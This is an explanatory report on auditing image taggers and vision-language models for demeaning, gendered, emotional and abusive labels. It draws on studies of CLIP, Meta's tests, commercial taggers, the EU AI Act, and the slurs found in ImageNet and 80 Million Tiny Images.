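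Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues then weighted each harmful result by the model's confidence, which changed the ranking of the models. BLIP-2 had done about as badly as CLIP, or worse, on some of the simple counts. With weighting, it did better than every size of CLIP, because its harmful labels had low confidence scores. Larger versions of CLIP now scored worse than smaller ones, although the simple counts had shown no consistent effect of size.

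An auditor of a finished product should use the product's own threshold if possible, since this determines what people see. But photo search may also show pictures that score below the threshold. If an app answers every search with its best matches, a picture with a very low score for *gorilla* could still come up when the user has no photographs of gorillas. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because a classifier's scores usually add up to 1 across its whole vocabulary. A score of 0.1 is then twice the average in a vocabulary of 20 labels, but 1,000 times the average in one of 10,000.

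### Counting by group

A strict incidence-based audit could stop once it finds one listed problem. Meta's test also compares groups, using an approach from the distribution-based methods in the first section.

Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues present most of their results as charts. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, a related Meta paper by Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), gives exact percentages for the face pictures. The table below compares three models of the same size. The supervised model learned from ImageNet's pictures and their labels. The two self-supervised models learned from pictures alone, one from ImageNet's and the other from a billion random public Instagram pictures. The researchers then trained all three models on the same labelled pictures so that the models could produce labels.

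| Label type | Model | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | Supervised, ImageNet | 2.3% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Self-supervised, Instagram | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Crime | Supervised, ImageNet | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
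| | Self-supervised, Instagram | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Human | Supervised, ImageNet | 37.4% | 18.5% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 58.7% | 58.2% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| | Self-supervised, Instagram | 78.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |

The supervised model clearly did worst. Surprisingly, it gave animal labels most often to lighter-skinned women. The researchers pooled all the animal labels, so a reader can't tell whether these were apes or dogs. Calling a white woman a dog is a different insult from calling a Black man a gorilla, so an auditor should publish the count for each label as well as the total.

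The "human" rows are a useful check on the others. The supervised model recognised a face or a person in well under half of the pictures, even though every picture was of a face. A model that never scored any label above 0.1 would get zero for harm, and only its zero for correct labels would reveal the problem.

Many of the smaller differences come from very few pictures. The four groups average about 745 pictures each, so 0.1% is roughly one picture. The smallest age group, people over 70, has 62 pictures. A much larger version of the Instagram model labelled one of them *prison*, which is 1.6% of the group.

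Self-supervised training looks much safer on the faces, but Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues found a different order on the everyday scenes. The self-supervised ImageNet model still gave the fewest harmful labels there, followed by the supervised ImageNet model. The models trained on Instagram were among the worst, whether they had learned from hashtags or from pictures alone. Their harmful labels were mostly animals, while the supervised ImageNet model's most common harmful label was *prison*. Supervised training also became more competitive on both sets when the researchers used a smaller network.

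This undercuts a main conclusion of Goyal, Duval and colleagues, that training on random Instagram pictures makes models less harmful than supervised training. They ran the label test only on the faces, and the everyday scenes gave the opposite result for the same kind of model. However, some of the animal labels in those scenes may have been correct. The list exempts dogs and cats but not the general label *animal*, which would be reasonable for a picture of someone on a horse. The researchers also tested only one trained copy of each model, so chance differences in training could explain part of the ranking.

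The results also depend on how the auditor defines the groups. The Fitzpatrick scale has three types for white skin, two for brown and only one for black, as Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues acknowledge. Meta's test combines types IV to VI as "darker". If a model made an error only with the darkest skin, including the other two types would lower the group's error rate.

Hall, Chern and Gustafson (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, found that choices that look like technical details can change the size of a gap between groups or even reverse it. They studied accuracy rather than listed labels, but there is little reason to think counts of listed labels are unaffected.

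Auditors can make the same kind of count in training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) checks the captions in a large collection of web images for 63 words related to crime. Middle Eastern people appeared with these words 206% more often than expected and Black people 51% more often, while white and East Asian people appeared with them 22% less often. Men appeared with them 57% more often than expected.

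These figures are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the raw numbers. An increase of 206% means about three times the expected number, which could still be few pictures if the group is small. A caption with a crime word may also be about a victim or a police officer rather than a criminal. The count is good evidence of what a model could learn to associate with each group, but weaker evidence that any particular caption is demeaning.

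### Looking at the doubtful cases

Meta's "possibly" labels always need a human check, because the word *beard* alone doesn't show whether the man in the picture has one. Harmful hits are worth checking too. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced a later Meta vision model, includes the same test on 2,955 of the faces. The model gave none of them an animal label and produced the crime label in only two instances, both with what looked like prison bars in the background.

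An auditor can keep such hits in the raw count and report their innocent explanation alongside it. Someone who sees *prison* attached to a face won't know about the bars, and the tag may do the same damage whatever caused it. The explanation is mainly useful to the developer, who learns from it that the model is reacting to the background.

When there are thousands of candidates, someone has to decide which to inspect first. To narrow their search for stereotypes, Wang and colleagues flagged captions that contained a word for something invisible, a word more specific than the human labels, or an object that was not in the picture. They flagged 11,328 of the 17,360 COCO captions (65%), but many were false alarms. For example, WordNet treats a *couple* as a kind of *group*, so the ordinary word *couple* could count as too specific.

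To shorten the list, they gave each concept $w$ a score for how strongly it goes together with any social group $g$:

$$\max_{g}\,\bigl[P(g,w)-P(g)\,P(w)\bigr]$$

$P(g,w)$ is the share of cases in which the group and the concept occur together, and $P(g)P(w)$ is the share expected if they were unrelated. The score is the first minus the second. Suppose women are in half of the pictures and babies in 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 2%. If they appear together in 3%, the score is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. Wang and colleagues kept concepts that scored above 0.005 and ranked them by how often the system used them wrongly.

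This works for common stereotypes but is a poor way to find rare insults. The score cannot exceed $P(w)$, so any concept that occurs in less than 0.5% of cases drops out, however strongly it is tied to one group. In a set of 17,360 pictures, an insult could occur more than 80 times and still not reach the reading list. A short list of known insults, like the four context-specific harms above, is a better way to find these rare cases.

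### What a count of zero means

The *DINOv2* result for animal labels is zero, which doesn't prove that the error can't happen. Similarly, a series of operations without a death doesn't prove that the surgery can't kill. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain a simple rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credit it to the statistician Hanley.

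Suppose that each image has the same probability $p$ of producing a hit. The probability of no hits in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor then looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A count of zero in $n$ trials is compatible with any rate up to about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is a good approximation when $n$ is more than about 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

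Meta's face set has 1,329 pictures of people with darker skin. If a model gives none of them an animal label, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/1,329, or 0.23%, which is about 2,250 errors per million photos. The true rate may be far lower, and could be zero, but a tagger with an error rate at the bound would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting no hits on this set. To lower the bound to one error per million, the auditor would need three million pictures with no hits.

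The bound is higher for smaller groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age groups. For the 62 people over 70, a count of zero is compatible with an error rate of up to 4.8%.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but two pictures of the same person are not, because whatever confuses the model in one is likely to be in the other. The set used by Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues appears to have one picture per participant, since the face detector failed on 29 videos and 2,982 is exactly 29 fewer than the 3,011 participants. However, they describe the set as having two videos per participant. If that is right, the 1,329 pictures show only about 665 people, and in the worst case the bound doubles to 0.45%.

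A more serious assumption is that the test pictures are a random sample of the photos that matter. Casual Conversations shows paid participants from five cities, cropped neatly to the face. People's own photos include blurred faces, odd angles and crowds. The rule gives a bound only for pictures like those in the test, and adding more of them would not extend it to other photos. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues also warn that their test will become unreliable if developers optimise for it, because the image sets are small.

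Finally, the rule assumes that the auditor would have noticed a hit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was as well as how many patients took part. In a tagging audit, thoroughness depends on the list, the threshold and the matching. *Gibbon*, for instance, is on the 2024 list of harmful labels but not the 2022 list.

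In the COCO captions, uncertainty about word senses was much larger than sampling uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' main estimate was 0 demeaning words in 17,360 captions, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.017%. Their upper bound from word senses was 5.6%, more than 300 times as high. Reading the 977 doubtful captions would have removed most of that uncertainty, whereas adding another 100,000 pictures would barely have reduced it.

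## Why are gender, emotion and character tags treated as problems on any image?

Auditors list these tags because each one makes a claim about a person that nobody can verify from the person's appearance. Katzman and colleagues group gender, emotion, character traits and physical attractiveness together for this reason. If a tagger calls someone *happy*, nobody can confirm it from the photograph. Even a word that is easy to picture, and so passes the imageability test described earlier, can have this problem.

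A tag belongs on the list only if the guess is too unreliable to be worth making, or if wrong guesses do serious harm. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since taggers sometimes get dogs wrong and nobody bans *dog*. The four kinds of tag differ a lot by this test. People know their own gender, and strangers usually guess it correctly. People often know their own emotions too, but an emotion can pass in seconds and the face is a poor guide to it. A single picture shows even less about character. Attractiveness is the viewer's opinion, so no further information about the person could make the tag correct.

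### Gender

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined the research behind software that infers gender from pictures. Keyes searched seven leading computer vision journals and conferences and found 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as something that shows in the body. Among papers mainly about gender recognition, 82.1% treated gender as something that shows in the body.

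The first figure is the most solid, because the papers either said that there were two categories or used data with only two labels. The second depends more on interpretation. Keyes judged that one paper treated gender as unchangeable partly because it listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", although age changes. In a more convincing example, a program had tagged someone as female and the researchers commented, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", without considering that the person might be transgender.

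Keyes also looked at 12 studies that used such software, mostly to research social media. None mentioned transgender people or discussed the software's two-category model. One compared the software's results with words like "wife" and "dad" in Twitter profiles. The results matched the profiles for 82% of the women and 86% of the men.

The harm a wrong gender tag does depends on how the tag is used. Some papers proposed bathroom alarms that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in, which could lead to a confrontation or a call to the police. Another proposed a billboard that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes points out that a transgender man who saw the billboard switch to dresses as he approached would probably not feel good about it. The harm from a wrong tag in a photo library is closer to that of the billboard than to that of the alarm.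 Keyes cites research linking repeated misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested how often commercial services make this mistake. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that the owners had added, and kept only clear pictures of a single face. They ran the pictures through the face analysis services of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, which sort each face into one of two genders.

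| Hashtag | Average share correct | Range across the four services |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | No correct answer available |

The figure in the last row had to be zero because the services offered only two answers, man or woman, and so could not have been right about anyone who is neither.

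The services were right about 98% of the time for the first two hashtags, so appearance seems to carry some information about gender. The case against gender tags depends on how the errors are distributed. Because transgender people are a small part of the population, a service can have high overall accuracy while misgendering three in ten transgender men, as happened in this sample. Keyes argues that errors that fall mainly on one group are discriminatory, however low the average error rate. The sample may exaggerate the gap, because transgender men who use the hashtag may look different from those who don't.

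Face analysis and tagging are separate products, even when one company sells both, so Scheuerman and colleagues also read the tags for 100 pictures per hashtag, this time including Google's tagger. A tagger scores each word independently, so one person can receive contradictory tags. Clarifai tagged a picture of a young woman both *boy* (0.91) and *girl* (0.904). Microsoft tagged a woman in a red dress *woman*, *girl*, *lady* and *man*. The services often used specifically female tags such as *actress* and *starlet*, but the researchers found only two comparable tags for men, *muscle man* and *male person*.

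Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, measured how accurate gender tags were. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, showing 290 men and 307 women. Each person had reported their own race and gender and was photographed with a neutral expression, in the same grey T-shirt, against the same white background. The researchers ran the portraits through six commercial taggers in October 2018. They counted a tagger as having identified a man if it gave the portrait more masculine tags than feminine ones, and a woman if it gave more feminine tags.

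| Tagger | Identified as men | Identified as women | No gender, or a tie | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67 | 329 | 201 | 23% | 87% |
| Clarifai | 359 | 128 | 110 | 100% | 41% |
| Google | 148 | 10 | 439 | 50% | 3% |
| IBM Watson | 141 | 127 | 329 | 41% | 40% |
| Imagga | 465 | 1 | 131 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | 434 | 13 | 150 | 98% | 4% |

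Imagga identified one of the 307 women as a woman and about 180 as men. Microsoft's tagger identified about 150 women as men, although the company's face analysis service did very well on women in the Instagram study. The taggers were also less accurate for some races. The study's regression implies that Clarifai got the gender right for 118 of the 197 Black people (60%) and 85 of the 109 Asian people (78%).

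The plain portraits may explain some of the errors, because they remove the clothes and surroundings that a tagger might normally use as clues. Microsoft's tags for one Asian woman in the grey T-shirt included *man*, *necktie* and *suit*, and Imagga's included *man* and *beard*. The taggers seem to have learned that certain words go together and applied them all.

Surroundings can mislead a tagger too. For *To "See" is to Stereotype* (2020), Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues placed portraits on backgrounds associated with one gender. Three of the five taggers they tested misgendered people once a background was present. Katzman and colleagues give a similar example from earlier research, in which systems often tagged female snowboarders as men. A tagger that infers someone's gender from a snowboard is using a stereotype even when the tag is correct.

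### Emotion

Strangers are much worse at reading emotions from faces than at guessing gender. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 studies on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but far from consistently.

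They identified three weaknesses in the evidence for reading emotions from faces. The link between an emotion and a facial expression is not reliable, because people who feel the same emotion make different faces. Adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. The link is not specific either, because people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Researchers have also not done enough to test how far the results hold across cultures and situations.

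The second weakness matters most for a tagger, because it has to infer the feeling from the face. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, and one in ten photographed people is angry. Among 1,000 photographed people, 30 of the 100 angry people would scowl, and so would 45 of the 900 others. A tagger that applied *angry* to every scowl would be wrong about 45 of the 75 people it tagged, or 60%. It would also miss 70 of the 100 angry people.

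People often need context to tell what emotion a face expresses. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. In the close-up, Serena's face seems to express something quite different from triumph. A study by Barrett and her co-authors, described in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, used photographs of professional actors because earlier studies had often asked ordinary people to pose a single emotion in response to a scenario with little detail, which encourages stereotyped faces. The same facial configuration could express anger, happiness or something else, depending on the situation.

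Some psychologists are less pessimistic. In a reply described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and others point out that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they do not match six basic emotions one to one. They recommend studying the face together with the voice and the movements of the head and body. That may well work better, but it offers little help to a tagger, which has only a single still image.

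The commercial taggers did worse than this debate would suggest, because they applied emotion tags to faces chosen for showing no emotion. Clarifai applied *joy*, *happiness*, *enjoyment* or *satisfaction* to 76% of the neutral portraits, and Imagga applied *happy* to 14%. Google applied the tag *emotion* to 19% without specifying which emotion. Clarifai applied emotion tags to about 85% of the men and 68% of the women, according to the study's regression.

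### Character, occupation and looks

Kyriakou and colleagues used the same portraits to count tags for character, occupation and attractiveness. The portraits are especially useful for this because everyone has a neutral pose and an identical shirt, so almost nothing in the pictures supports such a tag.

| Kind of tag | Examples | Share of portraits with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Character | *friendly*, *crazy*, *intelligence*, *confidence* | Clarifai 99% |
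| Occupation | *scientist*, *anchorperson*, *movie actor*, *athlete* | IBM Watson 34%, Clarifai 7% |
| Attractiveness | *pretty*, *sexy*, *handsome*, *cute* | Imagga 98%, Clarifai 72%, Google 5% |

Men received more character tags than women. Clarifai applied *intelligence* to 55 portraits, and 53 of them showed men. Women received more tags about their looks, and Clarifai used *cute*, *pretty*, *sexy* and *attractive* only for women. Google had only one such tag, *beauty*, and all 32 people who received it were women.

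The occupation tags differed even more by race. Kyriakou and colleagues report that Watson gave few of them to Black men. According to counts recovered from their regression, Watson gave an occupation tag to 44 of the 93 white men and 3 of the 93 Black men. Black women received them about as often as white men (49 of 104), so the low rate did not apply to Black people in general.

These comparisons belong to the distribution-based methods. A strict incidence-based audit would count *scientist* as a problem on any of these portraits, including those of white men. The comparisons add evidence about where the guesses come from, since nothing in the clothing or pose could explain why Watson tagged Black men so differently.

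The objection to attractiveness tags is different, because they do not guess at a fact that the image doesn't show. Clarifai gave fewer of them to Black people than to any other group. Making the rates equal would not solve the problem, because the service would still rate people's looks. No one asked for these ratings, and a developer who buys a tagger to sort photographs may not expect them.

People make such remarks too. *Social B(eye)as* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019) contains the taggers' output and descriptions of the same portraits by paid workers in India and the United States. An Indian worker called one woman *beautiful*, and an American worker called her a *pretty girl* with a *pleasant face*. The instructions may have encouraged such remarks, because the sample answer for a photograph of a man and a camel included *love* and *traveler*. Still, the taggers probably learned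 these words from people, and a developer could defend them as normal description.

The defence is weaker than it sounds because a tag looks like a finding, while a worker's compliment is one person's opinion. Imagga applied a complimentary tag to nearly every face. In another study, *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019), people who explained their views on the fairness of descriptions often mentioned the tags' accuracy and whether they were objective or subjective. Taggers can also work without these words, as Amazon and Microsoft did in 2018, when they applied no tags for character, emotion, occupation or attractiveness to any of the 597 portraits.

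### What the companies changed

In February 2020, Google emailed developers to say that its tagging service, Cloud Vision, would replace the labels *man* and *woman* with *person*, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson said that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited the company's principle against unfair bias. The four services in the Instagram study misidentified transgender men 29.5% of the time on average. The VentureBeat article gave the figure for services as 38%, which was Amazon's rate.

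In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022) checked whether Google had replaced its gender tags with *person*, as promised. In August 2021 they ran the same 597 portraits through five of the six taggers, leaving out Watson, which IBM was closing. Google no longer gave the portraits gender tags, age tags or *beauty*. But it didn't tag any of them *person* either, though it had used that tag in 2018. New tags included *human body*, *mammal* and *vertebrate*.

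The other companies had announced less, and their taggers had changed in less consistent ways. Amazon now identified 82% of men correctly, up from 23%, but only 43% of women, down from 87%. Microsoft still recognised few women (6%). Imagga applied attractiveness tags to 94% of portraits and had added *smasher* and *cover girl* to its vocabulary. Barlas and colleagues acknowledge that a tag's absence from one set of portraits does not prove that a company has deleted it. Google's announcement is therefore an important part of the evidence that it deleted tags.

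Clarifai put emotion tags on 91% of portraits in 2021, up from a reported 76% in 2018. Part of this increase may come from how the researchers sorted the tags. Their 2021 list of emotion tags includes *serious* and *energetic*, which their 2018 list counted only as character traits. But Clarifai had also started using some new emotion words on these neutral faces, including *angry*.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face analysis service would no longer infer emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair or makeup. It closed these features to new customers immediately and let existing customers use them until June 2023. Microsoft said it dropped emotion inference because scientists don't agree on what an emotion is, the inferences might not hold across regions and groups, and they raise privacy concerns. It kept the features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to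 blind people. A later section covers what blind people want from image descriptions.

This change did not remove gender from Microsoft's other image products. Its captioning service uses *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* by default, though developers can choose to replace them with *person*. An auditor therefore has to test each product separately, because a company's announcement about faces may not apply to its tags or captions.

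Amazon has kept both kinds of inference in the face analysis part of Rekognition, its image service, and tells developers how to interpret them. According to the documentation, the male or female result describes how a face looks in a particular image, not the person's gender identity. For example, the service might classify a male actor as female if he wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. Amazon advises against using the result for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services, and recommends it for aggregate statistics, such as the proportion of women on a social media platform.

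Amazon similarly warns that its emotion results describe how a face looks and not what the person feels, since someone who makes a sad face may not be sad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) reports that Barrett and her co-authors draw a very similar distinction between facial movements, which such software may detect, and their psychological meaning, which it does not. Amazon nevertheless names the results *happy*, *sad* and *angry*, which are words for feelings. People who see the finished product probably won't read the warning, even if the developer does.

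### What the EU AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned two groups of these inferences in certain settings. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble justifies this concern by citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues identified. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes images of faces. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A school's photo software could therefore tag a pupil as *smiling*, but tagging the pupil as *happy*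 would be much riskier.

The other ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age, character or attractiveness. The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

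Outside work and education, emotion recognition remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people exposed to it. The main obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them while leaving both bans in force. For this category, the new start date would be December 2027 at the latest.

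The Act is therefore much narrower than a typical audit list. An auditor could cite it against *angry* in software for monitoring employees, but not in a family photo album, and it gives no direct support for listing *woman* anywhere. For most of these tags, the auditor has to rely on the evidence about errors and harm.

### Does the tag describe identity or appearance?

Amazon's documentation suggests an objection to this argument, which is that *woman* may only mean that a person looks like a woman to most viewers, and *happy* that the face looks happy. A photograph is enough evidence to settle claims of that kind, and people searching their own pictures may want nothing more.

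Clarifai's face analysis service called its category "gender appearance" and returned *masculine* or *feminine*, while the other gender classifiers that Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed used *male* and *female*. Clarifai's wording is more honest because it describes appearance, but the service still put every face into one of two categories. The wording would also do little for a person who had written in capitals on Instagram that nobody should call them a girl, and whom every service with a gender classifier classified as female.

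The objection works better for emotion, where ordinary words separate the appearance from the feeling. A developer can replace *happy* with *smiling* and lose very little. Audits should make the same distinction. Barlas and colleagues put *smile* in the emotion category in their 2021 count, although a smile is visible. Amazon's tagger had applied it to 15% of the portraits. Since the faces were neutral, the fault was probably ordinary inaccuracy, and an auditor who lists *smile* as a problem tag would misidentify that fault.

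The tag *woman* has no equally convenient replacement. "Person who appears to be a woman" is accurate but clumsy, and it does not fit in a one-word tag. Counting tags cannot show whether readers take *woman* as a statement about identity.

The objection does not excuse the taggers in the 2018 audit, because they also failed by the standard of appearance. Few viewers would identify only one woman in pictures of 307 women, or see joy in three-quarters of a set of neutral faces. The tag *scientist* also had no visual basis in pictures of people wearing grey T-shirts.

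### Measuring bias needs the same categories

Auditors also need gender labels. Every comparison between women and men in this section depends on someone having sorted people by gender, as do the group results from Meta's test. If gender labels are always harmful, it seems that auditors should not use them either, but without them auditors could not have made some of the worst findings above.

An auditor can ask people how they describe themselves, which is part of the answer. The portraits in the Chicago Face Database come with each person's own account of their race and gender, and the Instagram users had chosen their own hashtags, so neither study needed software to guess. The researchers also kept the labels to themselves rather than showing them to anyone as a description of the person. Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed the pictures once they had finished.

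Self-description only partly removes the difficulty. The face database offered only two genders and four races, so auditors could not use it to test how taggers treat non-binary or mixed-race people. Scheuerman and colleagues had to merge #man with #transman and #woman with #transwoman to score services that returned only two genders, and they acknowledged the problems with this. Auditors may be unable to ask the people in pictures collected from the web, and then have to choose between guessing their gender and not measuring the gap.

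The EU's exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets seems to allow this kind of work, even when the label is race. This is reasonable, because a label that helps researchers count errors across thousands of pictures serves a different purpose from a tag on one person's photograph. An audit list should therefore specify whether each entry applies to the tags a product displays, its training data, or both.

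### Do vision-language models still volunteer these tags?

Newer systems can describe a picture in free text, so they can leave gender out without anyone deleting a tag. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four openly available models on pictures with no visible gender. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work for each of 15 occupations. A person checked every picture and removed any with visible signs of gender.

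When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models (two versions of Qwen and one of InternVL) almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, often referred to the person as male, including for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners.

The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. All four models labeled every firefighter male. They labeled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. One model, asked to explain its guess about a florist, wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job is not gender-specific, and then guessed male.

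The count in an incidence-based audit therefore depends on the question. An auditor would find almost no gender words in Qwen's free descriptions, but one in every answer to the second question. The free descriptions are better evidence of what a model includes by default, because the second question did not allow "I can't tell". The answers to the second question are still relevant to products that use a model to fill in a form with a gender field.

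The researchers also examined the networks' internal signals. For some occupations, such as babysitter, these signals favored "female" even though the model's output was "male". Developers who use the signals directly, for instance to rank search results, could introduce associations that never appear in the model's written descriptions.

The test used only pictures without visible gender cues, so it leaves the main question about gender tags open. According to the same study, models report gender accurately when it is visually clear, so they may still describe an ordinary portrait as "a woman smiling". All four models are also small and well behind today's leading ones. An auditor could find out whether current models still mention gender, emotion and character unprompted by giving them the 597 neutral portraits, asking for plain descriptions, and counting the same words that Kyriakou and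 colleagues counted in 2018.

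## How have audits searched for lewd and abusive content in tags and images?

Auditors search the labels for slurs and sexual insults, and separately search for pictures that should not be in the data or receive tags at all, such as sexual photographs taken without the person's consent. Searching the labels takes little effort, because even 20,000 of them fit in a spreadsheet, but searching the pictures is slow and unpleasant, because a voyeuristic photograph may have a label as innocent as *bikini*.

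Most audits for lewd and abusive content have examined training data. To test whether a finished tagger refuses to tag abusive pictures, an auditor would have to collect and upload such pictures, which would repeat the harm and might be a crime.

### Abusive words among the labels

In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen examined ImageNet's labels for people. The largest categories were harmless, including *gal* with 1,664 pictures and *grandfather* with 1,662. They also found *bad person*, *failure*, *kleptomaniac* and *loser*, along with many racist and misogynistic slurs. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled a "snob".

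The essay examines three levels of ImageNet: the hierarchy of categories, the categories themselves, and the individual labelled pictures. A search for forbidden words works only on the categories themselves. It would miss that ImageNet filed an old term for intersex people under *bisexual*, itself filed under *sensualist*. It would also miss a photograph, labelled *toy*, of a toddler in dirty clothes clutching a doll. Unlike the ImageNet team in its clean-up, the essay does not count the offensive labels, so it shows that they existed but not how common they were.

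The website ImageNet Roulette used these words to label photographs that visitors uploaded. Crawford and Paglen trained its classifier on the person categories alone, after removing proper nouns. The classifier labelled each face that a face detector found in a photograph, or the whole scene if the detector found none.

ImageNet Roulette was a demonstration rather than a measurement. Its classifier had only labels for people, so it could not label anything as *sky* or *necktie*. Most researchers trained their models on the competition categories, which include hardly any labels for people, so Roulette's insults are poor evidence about the products of the time. Crawford and Paglen acknowledged that the offensive results were "by design". Smithsonian Magazine reported that they took the site offline on 27 September 2019, saying that it had "made its point". In a statement in The Art Newspaper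 (2019), they welcomed ImageNet's plan to delete pictures of people but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would go far enough.

*Excavating AI* argues that deleting bad words cannot fix a dataset like ImageNet, because collecting and labelling pictures of people is political from the start. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) objects that the essay lumps together datasets that differ greatly in origin, purpose and consent. For an auditor, this is a fair complaint. The essay also criticises a Japanese dataset of facial expressions, for which ten models posed for researchers. ImageNet's pictures came from search engines, without the knowledge of the people in them. The label *angry* may be doubtful in both datasets, but the objection about consent applies much more strongly to ImageNet.

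In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran the word search on 80 Million Tiny Images, which apparently nobody had checked before. Researchers at MIT and New York University had built the dataset to train and test object recognition. Antonio Torralba, one of its creators, explained in The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* that the researchers had copied 53,464 nouns from WordNet without screening them, and that software had then downloaded pictures for each noun from search engines.

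Prabhu and Birhane went through the category names and counted the pictures under some of the slurs. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* reports that nine derogatory terms had more than 1,000 pictures each. One racial slur had nearly 2,000, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

The dataset had 79.3 million pictures, so nine terms with a thousand each make up about 0.01% of it. The average label had about 1,050 pictures if one divides by the 75,846 categories that Prabhu and Birhane list, or about 1,500 if one divides by Torralba's number of nouns. A slur therefore had about as many pictures as the average label. The counts mostly reflect how many images the software fetched per word, and are weak evidence of how often people use the slur online.

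The pictures were often ordinary. The Register saw a portrait of a woman and a picture of a mother holding her baby next to Santa, both labeled with a crude word for a prostitute. Deleting the label in such cases removes the insult, because the photograph is harmless without it.

A list made for one dataset can also be used to check another. Prabhu and Birhane looked for the 1,593 labels that ImageNet's cleaners had rejected in Tencent ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese technology company, and found at least 315 of them. The matches included *bad person* and *mamma's boy*, but also *orphan*, so the comparison repeated the first list's excessive caution.

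### Why MIT withdrew Tiny Images

The creators took Tiny Images offline in the week The Register contacted them. Torralba first said they had done so to remove the offending images and categories, but the laboratory then announced that it was withdrawing the dataset for good. The dataset held 80 million pictures, and at 32 by 32 pixels they were hard for people to recognise. Even a manual inspection could not guarantee that all the offensive ones would be removed.

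This was more than Prabhu and Birhane had asked for. They had recommended that the creators remove the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do. That would have been easy, since a few people could read all the nouns in days. But the laboratory gave up because of the pictures, which a list of bad words can't help screen.

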